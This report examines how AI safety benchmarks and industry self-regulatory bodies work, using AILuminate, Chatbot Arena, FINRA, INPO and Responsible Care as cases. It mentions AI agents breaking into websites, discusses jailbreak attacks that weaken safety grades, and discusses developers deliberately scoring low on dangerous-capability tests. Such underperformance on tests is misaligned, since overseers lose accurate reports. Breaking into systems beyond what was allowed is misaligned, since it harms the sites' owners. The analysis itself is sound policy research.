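AILuminate, from the engineering consortium MLCommons, is the closest thing AI has to a consortium-run safety measurement. MLCommons grew out of a group that tested the speed of AI hardware and software, and by early 2025 it had more than 125 members and affiliates, according to TechBullion's *MLCommons Enhances AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities*. It is a 501(c)(6) body, like the Frontier Model Forum. Unlike the Forum, it has a board that balances universities, small companies and large ones, as Ghosh, Luger and colleagues explain in *AILuminate* (2025). MLCommons developed the benchmark with the AI Verify Foundation, a subsidiary of a Singapore government agency.

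Anyone could join the working group that designed the test. Its eight workstreams had volunteer leaders, and the group made design decisions, such as which hazards to cover, by consensus. MLCommons' contractors made most business and infrastructure decisions. Participants have included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, universities and non-profit groups, according to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*. MLCommons' *AI Risk & Reliability* lists the organisation's president, Peter Mattson, as a senior staff engineer at Google, and the lead author of the benchmark paper works at Nvidia. Developers therefore helped to design a test of their own products, but they had to reach agreement with people who don't sell such products.

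The benchmark covers 12 kinds of hazard:

- physical: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons
- non-physical: non-violent crimes, defamation, hate, privacy and intellectual property
- contextual: sexual content, and specialised advice on subjects such as health, law, money and elections

A tester sends the model one prompt at a time and records one reply. This method excludes harm that develops over a long conversation and reveals little about AI agents that act on their own. The working group also left out bias and expert attackers. Ghosh and colleagues warn that an expert who adapted to a particular model would get a much higher rate of unsafe replies. PRISM Eval, a company that worked on the project, raised the success rate of its attack prompts from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds of improvement. Testing for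 ordinary malicious users is reasonable because they outnumber experts, but it makes models look safer than testing for experts would.

MLCommons says the current version of its safety test is still 1.0, although it announced the addition of French as version 1.1. Each language has 12,000 public practice prompts and another 12,000 that MLCommons keeps private for the official test. A developer can train on the practice prompts but shouldn't be able to train on the private ones. MLCommons also keeps secret its evaluator, a group of AI models that labels each reply as safe or unsafe. A developer with a copy could use it to filter out any reply the test would label unsafe, and so get a perfect score without a perfectly safe model. MLCommons therefore has to keep the private prompts and the evaluator secret from some of the consortium's own participants as well as from outsiders.

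### How a change of reference changes a grade

MLCommons first calculates the percentage of a model's replies that break its rules. It then divides that figure by the score of a reference system:

relative ratio = model's % of unsafe replies / reference system's % of unsafe replies

A ratio of 0.5 or less is graded "Very Good", between 0.5 and 1.5 "Good", from 1.5 up to 3 "Fair", and 3 or more "Poor". Only the top grade, "Excellent", has a fixed limit, which is 0.1% of replies, or 12 in 12,000.

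MLCommons takes its reference score from open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). It picks the two that do best on the test and uses the worse of their two scores. If a large commercial model gives 240 unsafe replies to the 12,000 private prompts, it scores 2%, but its grade also depends on which small open-weight models other companies have released.

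| Scores of the two safest small open models | Reference | Ratio for the 2% model | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0% and 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.33 | Good |
| 0.6% and 1.0% | 1.0% | 2.00 | Fair |
| 0.5% and 0.6% | 0.6% | 3.33 | Poor |

This example applies the real thresholds to invented scores. The commercial model gives the same replies in every row, but its grade drops from Good to Fair when someone releases a small model that scores 0.6%, and to Poor when someone releases another that scores 0.5%.

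Ghosh and colleagues intended something like this, since they expect the reference to improve and raise the standard for everybody. A fixed limit would eventually become too easy to meet. But the rule also guarantees that at least two small open models earn Good or better, however unsafe the whole field is. A buyer who sees only the grade can't tell whether the model has changed or the other models have.

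The rule also gives developers some influence over the standard. MLCommons' French-language results include two small open-weight models, Google's Gemma 2 9B and Microsoft's Phi 3.5 Mini, both graded Good. A company that released a much safer small model would make it harder for its own large models to earn good grades. This gives companies a slight reason not to release one, though nothing suggests that any company has acted on it.

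The evidence on whether developers' involvement makes tests more lenient is mixed. In results covering 39 systems, MLCommons graded none Excellent and only three Very Good. Developers who wanted an easy test would probably not have set a top grade that none of those systems could reach. But a company can still describe its model as "Good", which on this scale means about as safe as the best small open models.

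### Errors, missing names and withheld results

Some of AILuminate's weaknesses look like ordinary measurement error. Ghosh and colleagues say that the uncertainty around a score can span several grades, and they attribute this mainly to the evaluator. They tuned it to miss as few unsafe replies as possible, so it raises many false alarms. They argue that this matters less than it seems, because the false alarms also affect the reference models' scores.

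Shared errors don't fully cancel out in a ratio, though. MLCommons reports that the evaluator in its newer jailbreak test labelled 17.1% of unsafe replies safe and 29.7% of safe replies unsafe. Suppose a model gives unsafe replies 5% of the time and the reference 2% of the time. The true ratio is 2.5, which earns a grade of Fair. With those error rates, the evaluator would flag about 32.4% of the model's replies and 30.8% of the reference's, for a ratio of 1.05 and a grade of Good. An evaluator probably makes fewer mistakes on plain refusals, so the real distortion should be smaller. But it still pushes grades towards the middle, which favours the least safe models over the safest, whoever made them.

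The jailbreak test, still a draft at version 0.5, repeats the safety test with jailbreaks added. Of the 39 text models, 35 got a lower grade under attack, and none scored above Good. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that several frontier models had earned Good or Very Good ratings under normal conditions, and that every model tested became less safe under attack. The consortium published this unflattering finding even though many developers belong to it. It did not name the models, which spares each developer embarrassment, though MLCommons says this is its policy for any benchmark still in development.

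Developers have also kept individual results out of the main safety test. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* names three systems that qualified for inclusion but whose makers had prohibited benchmarking or asked for their results to be omitted: xAI's Grok 3 preview, Tencent's Hunyuan TurboS and Nvidia's modified version of Llama. This is direct evidence that developers influenced which results the public saw, though nothing suggests they changed a score. If less safe models drop out more often, the published list will look safer than the market, but showing that would require the missing scores.

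A new programme could increase developers' involvement. MLCommons (2026) announced it in February with backing from Google, Microsoft, Qualcomm and the accounting firm KPMG. Developers would use practice tests to tune a model before an official test, and MLCommons would condense the results into a "risk label" for buyers. Practice is useful if it leads developers to fix real faults. Much will depend on how many official attempts a developer can make and whether it has to publish all of them. A well-known capability ranking has already had trouble with this.

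### The best of 27 attempts

Chatbot Arena ranks models by popular vote. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The ranking measures capability, or at least how much people like a model's answers, and provides almost no information about safety.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) documented that Meta privately tested 27 model variants on the Arena before releasing Llama 4. In its simulations, testing 20 variants raised the expected best score by about 50 points, according to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong et al., 2026).

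A developer that tests many variants and publishes only the best score can get an inflated result even if every vote is honest. If 27 variants are equally good and their measured scores scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will on average be about 20 points too high, because picking the highest favors variants that scored well by chance. A rival that submits a single model doesn't get this advantage, since one variant's score will on average match its true value.

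This is the clearest example of bias among the capability cases. The error goes in a predictable direction, and the developer that makes the most attempts benefits most. The variants may also have differed in quality, and a company can legitimately choose its best one. The bias comes from using the same votes to choose the winner and to advertise it. If the Arena had hidden those votes and collected new ones for the chosen variant, most of the bonus would have disappeared.

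The same selection could occur in a safety test. A developer might run one test on 27 versions of a model, release the version with the fewest failures and publish its score. The published failure rate would then be lower than the true one. No comparable case is publicly known for a safety benchmark, but AILuminate's planned service would have to guard against this selection.

### Funding a test and seeing the answers

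FrontierMath, another capability test, is a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Epoch AI, an independent research group, built it with money from OpenAI. OpenAI also got access to many of the problems and solutions, which its competitors didn't have. The public learned of the arrangement only after Epoch had launched the benchmark.

A company with the answers could train a model on them. More subtly, it could study what kinds of problem the benchmark contains and concentrate its training there. Dave and colleagues use the case as their example of a sponsor that may learn how a test distributes credit before its rivals do. The case establishes a conflict of interest and a late disclosure, but no public evidence shows that OpenAI trained on the problems. A tester could check whether OpenAI's scores were biased by comparing the company's results on problems it had seen with its results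 on equally hard ones it hadn't.

FrontierMath also had faults unrelated to its sponsor. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, as it reported in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Such errors can lower every developer's score. An independent body made these errors and then fixed them, so removing developers from a test doesn't guarantee that the test is accurate.

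### OpenAI's two reversals on coding tests

SWE-bench Verified is a capability test in which a model fixes bugs in real software. OpenAI created it from an older academic benchmark by having programmers remove unfair problems. For a while it was one of the main ways developers compared coding models, so a company that sold such models had chosen the problems used to test its rivals' models.

In February 2026 OpenAI announced that the benchmark was no longer a good measure of coding ability. It had audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% of those, or about 82, had faulty checks that rejected correct answers. A model that solved every problem correctly might therefore have scored only about 84%. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems, which would have raised their scores.

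This looks like an ordinary error that the developer later corrected. The faulty checks could lower OpenAI's own scores as well as everyone else's, so OpenAI is unlikely to have planted them. A sceptic might still wonder whether a company retires a benchmark when it no longer helps sales. In this case, others could check the reasons, and Epoch AI also rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then later retracted that recommendation too. The second reversal suggests that OpenAI hadn't examined the replacement closely enough. It doesn't suggest bias, since a company protecting a favourable test would have no reason to withdraw its support. But the two episodes show how much influence a single developer's opinion of a benchmark can have. A consortium's endorsement would have more, so the consortium would need to audit a test before recommending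 it.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can figure out unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard set-up and 99.9% with one that used features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in its working memory.

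Both numbers are correct. The foundation uses 62.7% to compare Astra with other companies' models because the standard set-up is the same for all of them. OpenAI's claim that Astra "saturates" the benchmark is true only of the second score. In its headline, The Next Web attributed OpenAI's number to the software around the model rather than the model itself.

The measurement doesn't show bias, because an outside body ran the test and disclosed both results. OpenAI's description is selective, as advertising usually is. OpenAI could reasonably argue for the higher number, since a customer who buys the model may also get the features that produced it. But a buyer comparing two companies' models would be misled if one company quoted the result from its best set-up and the other quoted the result from the standard one.

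ARC-AGI-3 is a capability test, but this result may be the most useful of the four for thinking about safety. Suppose a similar test measured hacking skill, and a developer had promised extra safeguards for any model that scored above 80%. The model would score below the threshold with the standard set-up and far above it with the developer's own. The developer would now prefer the lower score. In a test for dangerous abilities, a company can benefit from not trying very hard to get a high score, and this is harder to detect than an inflated score. METR's three widely different estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol show that a scoring rule can have an equally large effect.

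### What is wrong with safety benchmarks in general

The four capability cases are famous, so they can't show how common developer influence is. Two studies from 2026 covered safety benchmarks as a group, and a third used a simulation.

Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and classified each by the kinds of risk it covers, how it turns results into a measure of risk, and how well that measure connects to real-world harm. Besides the heavy reliance on known risks and pass-or-fail rates, they found that only five benchmarks tested for failures that machine-learning researchers had already documented elsewhere, such as a model performing worse on data unlike its training data. Nearly all the benchmarks came with some disclosure of uncertainty about their labels. These faults are serious, but Yu and colleagues didn't sort the benchmarks by who built or paid for them, so we can't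 tell from their review whether developers' tests are worse than anyone else's.

It does show that careful outsiders make mistakes. Yu and colleagues propose weighting a model's failures by how often users make each kind of request:

estimated exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × share of queries of that kind

Claude 3 Haiku refused 80.6% of requests for violent or extremist material, which made up 0.79% of queries, and 84.8% of requests for sexual content, which made up 5.93%. Yu and colleagues' formula gives about 1.5 exposures per 1,000 queries for violence and 9 for sexual content, but they report 11.5 and 1.2, which reverses the order. They may have mixed up the rows or used different inputs from those they printed. This kind of mistake benefits nobody, and it is easy to catch because they published the formula and the numbers.

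Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks about how they see their work. Each interview lasted about an hour, and all took place between November 2025 and January 2026. Four of the developers worked in industry at the time and one at a university. Their benchmarks covered subjects such as mental health, bias and toxic language.

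None of the industry interviewees described relying on published benchmarks to decide whether a product was safe. Their companies used internal tests, attacks by their own staff, user logs and complaints, and kept revising these methods. Outsiders rarely see any of this. One interviewee thought companies often publicised safety benchmarks "as a part of PR campaign". Another worried that benchmarks gave developers a false sense of safety, but thought they could be useful for holding developers to account if they weren't influenced by the developers' own work on models.

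Only one of the five regularly updated his benchmark. He assumed models would absorb any prompt he published, and gave each dataset an expected expiry date. The others had no plans to update theirs, mostly because updating was expensive and they had little incentive. One had meant to maintain his but never found out whether anybody used it.

The study interviewed only five people, recruited through the researchers' own contacts and social media, so they can't represent the whole field, and they may have presented themselves favourably. It is therefore better at suggesting a mechanism than at measuring one. If companies keep their most useful tests to themselves and nobody maintains the public ones, public safety scores may become less informative even if no developer interferes with them. A consortium could help by paying for maintenance and collecting evidence from members about which tests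 still detect problems, but this would also give those members a say in which tests are kept.

### Simulating an evaluator that sells access

Dave and colleagues built a simulated market to see how evaluators affect developers' behaviour. Six invented AI companies compete for 51 groups of customers over 40 rounds, each representing about a month. The companies divide their budgets among research, safety and product work. An evaluator publishes scores, and then investors, customers, the press and a regulator react. In some runs the companies, investors and regulator follow fixed rules, and in others language models make decisions for them.

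The main experiment tested the effect of secrecy, which AILuminate also relies on. Dave and colleagues compared public benchmarks with private ones and measured the gap between a product's score and how well it served the customers whose needs the benchmark best matched. In the language-model runs, private tests shrank the gap on ten of 13 benchmarks but widened it on three. The gap widened when the hidden version shifted credit towards abilities the companies had already developed most. In one of the three, a test of clinical reasoning, the hidden version gave less credit for medical knowledge and more for general reasoning, where the companies were already strong, so their scores rose although their products were no better for those customers.

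A smaller experiment examined what Dave and colleagues call evaluator capture, in which the evaluator depends on money from the companies it tests. The evaluator began selling extra attempts, and each company published its best result. It also began giving paying companies an early look at how new benchmarks would distribute credit. Some companies also had money from a parent firm to spend on attempts. The table shows the changes in the two language-model runs, each compared with a matching run in which the evaluator sold nothing.

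| Change when the evaluator sold access | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between scores and customer satisfaction | +0.011 | +0.008 |
| Average safety across companies | −0.009 | −0.012 |
| Market concentration | −0.019 | −0.039 |
| Market share of one company, "Apex" | +0.069 | +0.093 |

The gap widened both times, as expected from the 27 variants, but a change of 0.01 is tiny in a simulation where the companies' abilities start between 0.08 and 0.55. Safety also fell slightly. Apex gained market share while cutting its spending on safety, so customers weren't rewarding it for being careful.

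Market concentration (the sum of squared market shares) fell in both of these runs. It rose by 0.041 in 30 runs with fixed rules, but a difference that large could easily arise by chance (p ≈ 0.20). Dave and colleagues say that neither effect is established. The results therefore don't support critics who expect a captured evaluator to entrench the largest developers, or anyone who expects the opposite.

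Several assumptions make an effect easier to find. Scores appeared without the usual delay, which maximised the influence of extra attempts, and a published score could only rise. Dave and colleagues also made the early look at new benchmarks strong enough that its effect would exceed the random variation between runs. They chose the formula for customer satisfaction themselves and present the results as hypotheses to test on real markets.

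The larger problem for a body like SAFA is that the simulation contains no standards bodies or consortia, and its companies buy attempts at a test without helping to write it. Safety is one of six abilities in the model, and most of the benchmarks measure the other five. The experiment therefore provides weak evidence about selling access to tests that mainly measure capabilities, and none about developers choosing which dangers to test for or where to set the threshold.

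### Results that developers publish against their own interest

Developers publish many bad safety results about their own models, which we wouldn't expect if their interests reliably shaped those results. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 includes how often repeated attacks eventually succeeded with the extra safeguards off, though the company could have reported only the much lower rate per attempt. OpenAI rated its own GPT-5.6 "High" for risk in cybersecurity and biology, which commits the company to stronger safeguards under its own rules.

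These admissions are evidence against the view that a developer's safety report is merely marketing. They are weaker evidence that the reports are unbiased, because outsiders don't know what the companies left out. A company might publish four embarrassing results and withhold a fifth that was worse. Some admissions also hurt a company less than they seem to. Customers can read a "High" rating in cybersecurity as a sign that a model is very capable, and a failure with the safeguards switched off can make the safeguards look good.

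A better check would compare developers' safety tests with outside tests of the same danger. One such test is DualChem, a chemistry benchmark that Scale AI, a company that sells data and testing services to AI developers, built with CAISI, which the government recently renamed. It has 600 questions whose answers could be used for good or bad purposes. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models and kept the questions private so that models couldn't train on them. The models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could be misused.

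That result is less comforting than a "Good" from AILuminate, but we can't attribute the difference to who wrote the test. DualChem contains ambiguous questions about one science, while AILuminate contains plainly hazardous ones across 12 categories, and they use different scoring methods. Every comparison of existing benchmarks has this problem, because developers and outsiders tend to choose different dangers, methods and models. No study has randomly assigned developers and independent teams to design tests for the same danger, so nobody knows how much a developer's role by itself changes the results.

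## Do self-regulatory bodies hold their own members to account?

Even an accurate test achieves little if companies face no consequences for failing it. Three older American schemes have had to deal with members that fell short: FINRA, which supervises brokers and which SAFA's planners reportedly took as their model; the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects nuclear plants; and Responsible Care, the chemical industry's safety and environmental programme. FINRA can put a member out of business, while Responsible Care punished nobody in its first decade.

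### FINRA and the law behind it

FINRA is a private non-profit organisation with more than 3,200 member firms. Nearly every firm that trades securities for the public has to join. According to FINRA's *2025 Industry Snapshot*, federal law makes FINRA responsible for supervising its members, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises FINRA. The SEC reviews changes to FINRA's rules and hears firms' appeals against FINRA penalties.

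FINRA's members fund it through fees that rise with their income and with trading volume. FINRA's *2025 Annual Budget Summary* (2025) forecast operating revenue of $1,461 million. Trading and industry income grew, and FINRA returned $150 million to its members (*2025 Annual Financial Report*, 2026). A fee tied to income partly answers the complaint that testing costs fall hardest on small firms. FINRA also budgets for no income from fines and doesn't base staff pay on them (*Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies*), so its staff have no financial reason to punish members or to spare them.

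The board includes people from member firms, but a majority must come from outside the industry, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (July 2026). Its three contributors, two of them former government AI officials, mention a worry about "composition drift", in which the outsiders' interests change over time and the board loses its focus on the public.

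FINRA does use its powers. The annual figures in its *Key Statistics* add up to 19 firms expelled and 1,102 people barred from the industry between 2020 and 2024. Nineteen firms is only about 0.6% of the current membership, but membership is compulsory, so an expelled broker has to close or find another business.

It is harder to tell whether FINRA is strict enough. The law firm Eversheds Sutherland counted 431 disciplinary actions in 2025, down from 552 the year before, although fines rose from $59 million to $75 million (ThinkAdvisor, 2026). Brian Rubin, who worked on the count, said there were fewer brokers and that FINRA had been resolving problems with firms instead of taking enforcement action, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers*. These statistics don't distinguish firms that fixed a fault after talking privately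 with FINRA from firms that got away with one.

Some lawyers also say FINRA is harder on small firms. In InvestmentNews' *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA’s ire*, a FINRA spokesperson denied that formal actions against small firms had risen by 90% since 2020, but acknowledged a "far more modest increase". FINRA sometimes punishes large members too. For example, it fined UBS Financial Services $20 million for breaking anti-money-laundering rules (FINRA's *News Releases & Statements*).

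A voluntary AI body could copy FINRA's fees and the make-up of its board. It would lack:

- compulsory membership
- fines that a member can't escape by resigning
- the power to close a business or end someone's career
- a public agency that supervises the body itself

The companies behind SAFA had wanted the last of these until the White House plan stalled. Members could agree by contract to pay fines, but a developer that resigned or was expelled could keep selling its models.

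In 2004 the SEC, a powerful public regulator, also tried a voluntary scheme, which let the largest investment banks assess their own risks. Four years later, after Bear Stearns and others had badly misjudged their mortgage investments, the SEC's chairman ended the programme and called it "fundamentally flawed". The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling cited the programme in its 2011 report as a warning to the oil industry.

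Even FINRA's full powers might not be enough for AI. Brokers leave records of trades and payments that an examiner can check against the rules, while there is no settled way to measure how dangerous a model is. The Council on Foreign Relations article also recommends stricter limits on industry funding than FINRA's. AI companies would pay for shared testing equipment, but none of their money would go towards defining "safe" and "tested".

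### INPO and the nuclear plants

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated recommended strict government standards and told the industry to also set and police its own. Two months after the commission's report, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Most of its board members were chief executives of the companies it would inspect.

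The National Commission studied INPO as a possible model for offshore drilling and described how INPO worked around 2010. A team of around 20 inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. A third were permanent inspectors, and another third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months. The rest came from rival plants for that one inspection, and none could come from the utility being inspected. The team spent two weeks at the site and watched operators handle simulated emergencies. INPO matched industry salaries, so it could hire people who knew as much as the staff they were inspecting. Its budget was $99 million, or just under $1 million per reactor.

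The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) graded each site from 1 (the best) to 5 (problems serious enough to shut the plant). Once a year, INPO's president met privately with the 26 utility chief executives and showed them every site's grade. About 40% of sites got a 1, and 10 to 15% got a 3 or 4. The chief executive responsible for a 4 had to explain it to the others during the meeting. At the dinner that followed, INPO named only the sites with a 1.

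Besides embarrassment, a poor grade from INPO could mean higher insurance premiums. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer for the utilities, could see the grades and charged less for better plants. It also required each utility to belong to INPO or show that it had arranged equivalent oversight. No utility had ever tried to leave. Membership was voluntary on paper, but a utility that resigned would probably have lost its insurance.

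INPO's reputation dates largely from its dispute with Philadelphia Electric. Beginning in December 1984, its inspectors reported serious problems at the company's Peach Bottom plant, where they learned of employees asleep on the job. INPO sent more inspectors, held meetings and wrote letters, but the company did not respond adequately. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, ordered the plant to shut down. A panel of industry experts convened by INPO then condemned the company's recovery plan. Several of the company's top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

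At Peach Bottom, INPO helped remove the management of a powerful member, which is more than most trade bodies have done. The case is often cited as proof that an industry can discipline its own members. But INPO had complained for more than two years before the plant closed, and it was the government that ordered the closure. INPO's criticism probably frightened the company much more once it needed the NRC's permission to restart.

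Joseph Rees made the best-known case for INPO in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), where he argued that the Three Mile Island accident had shown the utilities that any one of them could ruin the rest. He drew on well over a hundred interviews, which are good evidence of how the pressure felt to people in the industry but weaker evidence of how much safer INPO made the plants. The industry later cut its rate of radiation accidents to a sixth of its 1980s level, but the NRC had also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. Every utility belonged to INPO, so there were no non-members to compare them with.

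INPO's methods depend on secrecy. Only chief executives and site managers receive the assessments, and INPO removes the plant's name when it circulates a lesson from one plant to others. This may make staff more open with inspectors. But people who live near a plant can't find out that it got a 4, and outside researchers can't check whether INPO grades generously. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a longtime critic of nuclear plant safety, has accused INPO of not inspecting some plants rigorously enough and asked whether industry funding compromises it. INPO tells the NRC when it finds serious problems, but this protects the public only if INPO correctly judges which problems are serious.

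### Responsible Care and the chemical makers

Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, began in Canada in 1985, after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted it in 1989 and made it a condition of membership. Members had to follow more than 100 management practices, but each company chose its own targets, so a company could satisfy the rule on reducing waste by using less office paper. Members graded their own progress every year, and no outsider checked. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled anyone for falling short.

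King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), asked whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They used government records of toxic emissions from 3,606 facilities, which belonged to about 1,500 firms, for 1987 to 1996. Between 130 and 160 of those firms were members in any year after the programme began. A plain total of pounds emitted would have been misleading because some chemicals are far more poisonous than others, so King and Lenox weighted each one:

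facility's emissions = sum of (pounds of each chemical ÷ pounds that trigger an emergency report)

The trigger is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. King and Lenox then estimated what a facility of a given size and line of business would normally emit, and scored each facility by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate.

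Dirtier companies were more likely to join. That isn't necessarily bad, because they had the most to learn, and dirty companies generally improved faster than clean ones. But members improved more slowly than non-members. The whole industry cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. After 1990, non-members began improving faster, while members continued at about their old pace.

King and Lenox were cautious about concluding that Responsible Care had made its members worse. When they allowed for lasting differences between companies, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. That method can detect an effect only from companies that joined or left during the study, and few did. Members might also have looked worse because they reported their emissions more honestly. The safer conclusion is that King and Lenox found no sign that the programme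 had sped up its members' improvement. They suspected that some companies had joined to improve their reputation and then made little effort, since outsiders couldn't easily tell them from the sincere ones.

In two later studies covering 1988 to 2001, the economists Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried harder to separate the programme's effect from differences between the companies that joined and those that didn't. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013) estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to similar plants outside the programme, a worse result than King and Lenox found.

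The second study, *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), found the opposite for accidents. It estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69.3%. This estimate assumes that regulators' pressure over pollution influenced whether a firm joined but did not otherwise affect accidents. Comparing members with similar non-members gave a lower figure of 0.66 accidents. Both methods found a benefit, but its size is very uncertain.

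Both results can be right. An explosion destroys a company's own equipment, injures its own workers and appears in the news, so advice on preventing one is worth following even if nobody checks. Much of the harm from routine emissions falls on other people, and a company that ignored the advice on pollution saved money.

In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that after some initial resistance the chemical industry's association introduced third-party verification and a way to discipline members. He thinks the changes helped, though he also credits his own research with prompting them. The evidence from emissions is mixed. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) preliminarily found that members' emissions fell relative to other chemical plants' after certification began in 2005. But members still polluted more than non-members, and their own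 emissions fell no faster than before, so it is hard to credit certification with the whole change. Nearly 1,200 facilities now undergo third-party audits, according to the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers 2024*.

### What made the difference

| | FINRA | INPO | Responsible Care before 2002 | SAFA, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for a failing member | Fines, expulsion, bans on individuals | Pressure from other chief executives, higher premiums, a report to the regulator | Expulsion in theory | Not decided |
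| Public authority behind it | SEC | NRC | None that enforced the codes | None planned |
| How anyone knows a member is failing | Examiners check records and trades | Inspectors visit and grade the plant | Members graded themselves | Tests whose meaning experts dispute |
| Do members compete for customers? | Yes | Mostly not | Yes | Yes |

Three cases can't show which row matters most, because FINRA and INPO had real penalties, a public regulator and outside inspection, while early Responsible Care had none of these. King and Lenox suggested that self-regulation may need explicit penalties administered by "informed outsiders", who could be a public regulator, independent certifiers, or journalists and campaign groups that publicise poor performance. INPO's outsider was the NRC, which King and Lenox, borrowing from Rees, called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". They noted that INPO had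 twice shown the NRC its own assessment of a member.

AI differs most from nuclear power in how companies compete. In *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (2015), James Ellis, a former head of INPO, listed reasons why other industries have struggled to copy INPO. Utilities served separate regions, ran nearly identical technology and had no trade secrets to protect from one another. A chief executive who saw another utility get a bad grade could lend it engineers and lose nothing. But if Google's chief executive learned privately that OpenAI's newest model had failed a safety test, he would have a reason to tell customers. OpenAI would expect this and might give inspectors as little information as possible.

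Brokers compete fiercely, but FINRA still supervises them, since a body with legal powers doesn't need its members to like or help each other. Rivalry seems to be a serious obstacle mainly for a body that relies on trust and peer pressure, as INPO partly does. SAFA would be in a difficult position because its members would be competitors and it would have no legal powers.

A safety body also needs some distance from the industry's lobbyists. The American Petroleum Institute wrote many of the safety standards for offshore drilling while also lobbying against regulation. Industry officials told the National Commission that the institute's standards had come to express the "lowest common denominator", which almost every operator could already meet. The government had copied many of them into its own rules, so federal regulation had the same weakness. INPO, by contrast, doesn't lobby. Google,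 OpenAI and Anthropic all lobby in Washington on AI bills, and SAFA would be more credible if their lobbyists had no part in writing its standards.

### Whether a common fear is enough

Supporters of industry self-regulation reply that AI developers share the fear that united the nuclear utilities. Akhil Bhardwaj, a management scholar at the University of Bath, makes this argument in Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*. Public support for nuclear power fell from 69% in 1977 to 46% in 1979, and every utility suffered for a failure at one plant. AI companies could likewise accept each other's scrutiny to protect themselves, even without trusting one another.

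A shared fear of disaster gives companies good reason to watch their rivals, but not always enough reason to behave well themselves. Suppose five developers would each lose $10 billion if any one of them caused a disaster. One of them can save $300 million by skipping a safeguard, which raises the chance of a disaster by two percentage points. This adds $200 million to its own expected losses, so it still has an expected gain of $100 million. The expected loss to all five is $1 billion, so the group would want to stop it. A penalty of more than $100 million would make skipping the safeguard unprofitable. The utilities faced penalties of this kind through their insurance premiums and the threat of a shutdown.

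The chemical industry had the same fear after Bhopal, but it didn't make members cut pollution faster than other companies. Later research did find an improvement in accidents, and Bhopal was an accident. This gives some support to Bhardwaj's argument, at least for the kind of event that companies fear.

No AI incident has changed the whole industry as Three Mile Island changed nuclear power, though OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face and an Australian government website. Bhardwaj doesn't think fear can replace state regulation. He wants mandatory reporting, independent evaluation and legal enforcement behind any private scheme, and he accepts that nuclear materials are easier to count than algorithms. If AI developers respond as the chemical companies did, a voluntary body would do most to prevent spectacular failures that the public could trace to one company. It would do much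 less about harms that build up slowly among users, because no single developer would expect to be blamed for them.

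## When does a joint safety standard become a restraint on competition?

The penalties that make a self-regulatory body effective also give it power over competition. If customers and insurers refused any model without SAFA's approval, the three conveners could withhold that approval from a rival. They could also agree to do less about safety than each would have done alone. Competition law (antitrust law in the US) can punish both. But it still lets rivals cooperate in many ways, because a shared crash dummy or a shared test saves money and helps buyers compare products.

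### How courts judge agreements between rivals

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits every contract "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody, so courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes two ways courts identify these. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal "per se", without examining their effects. Courts judge most other joint work under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

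A safety benefit doesn't automatically justify a restraint on competition. In National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978), a professional society had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence. The society could have defended its rule by arguing that it made competition work better, but not by arguing that competition itself was dangerous.

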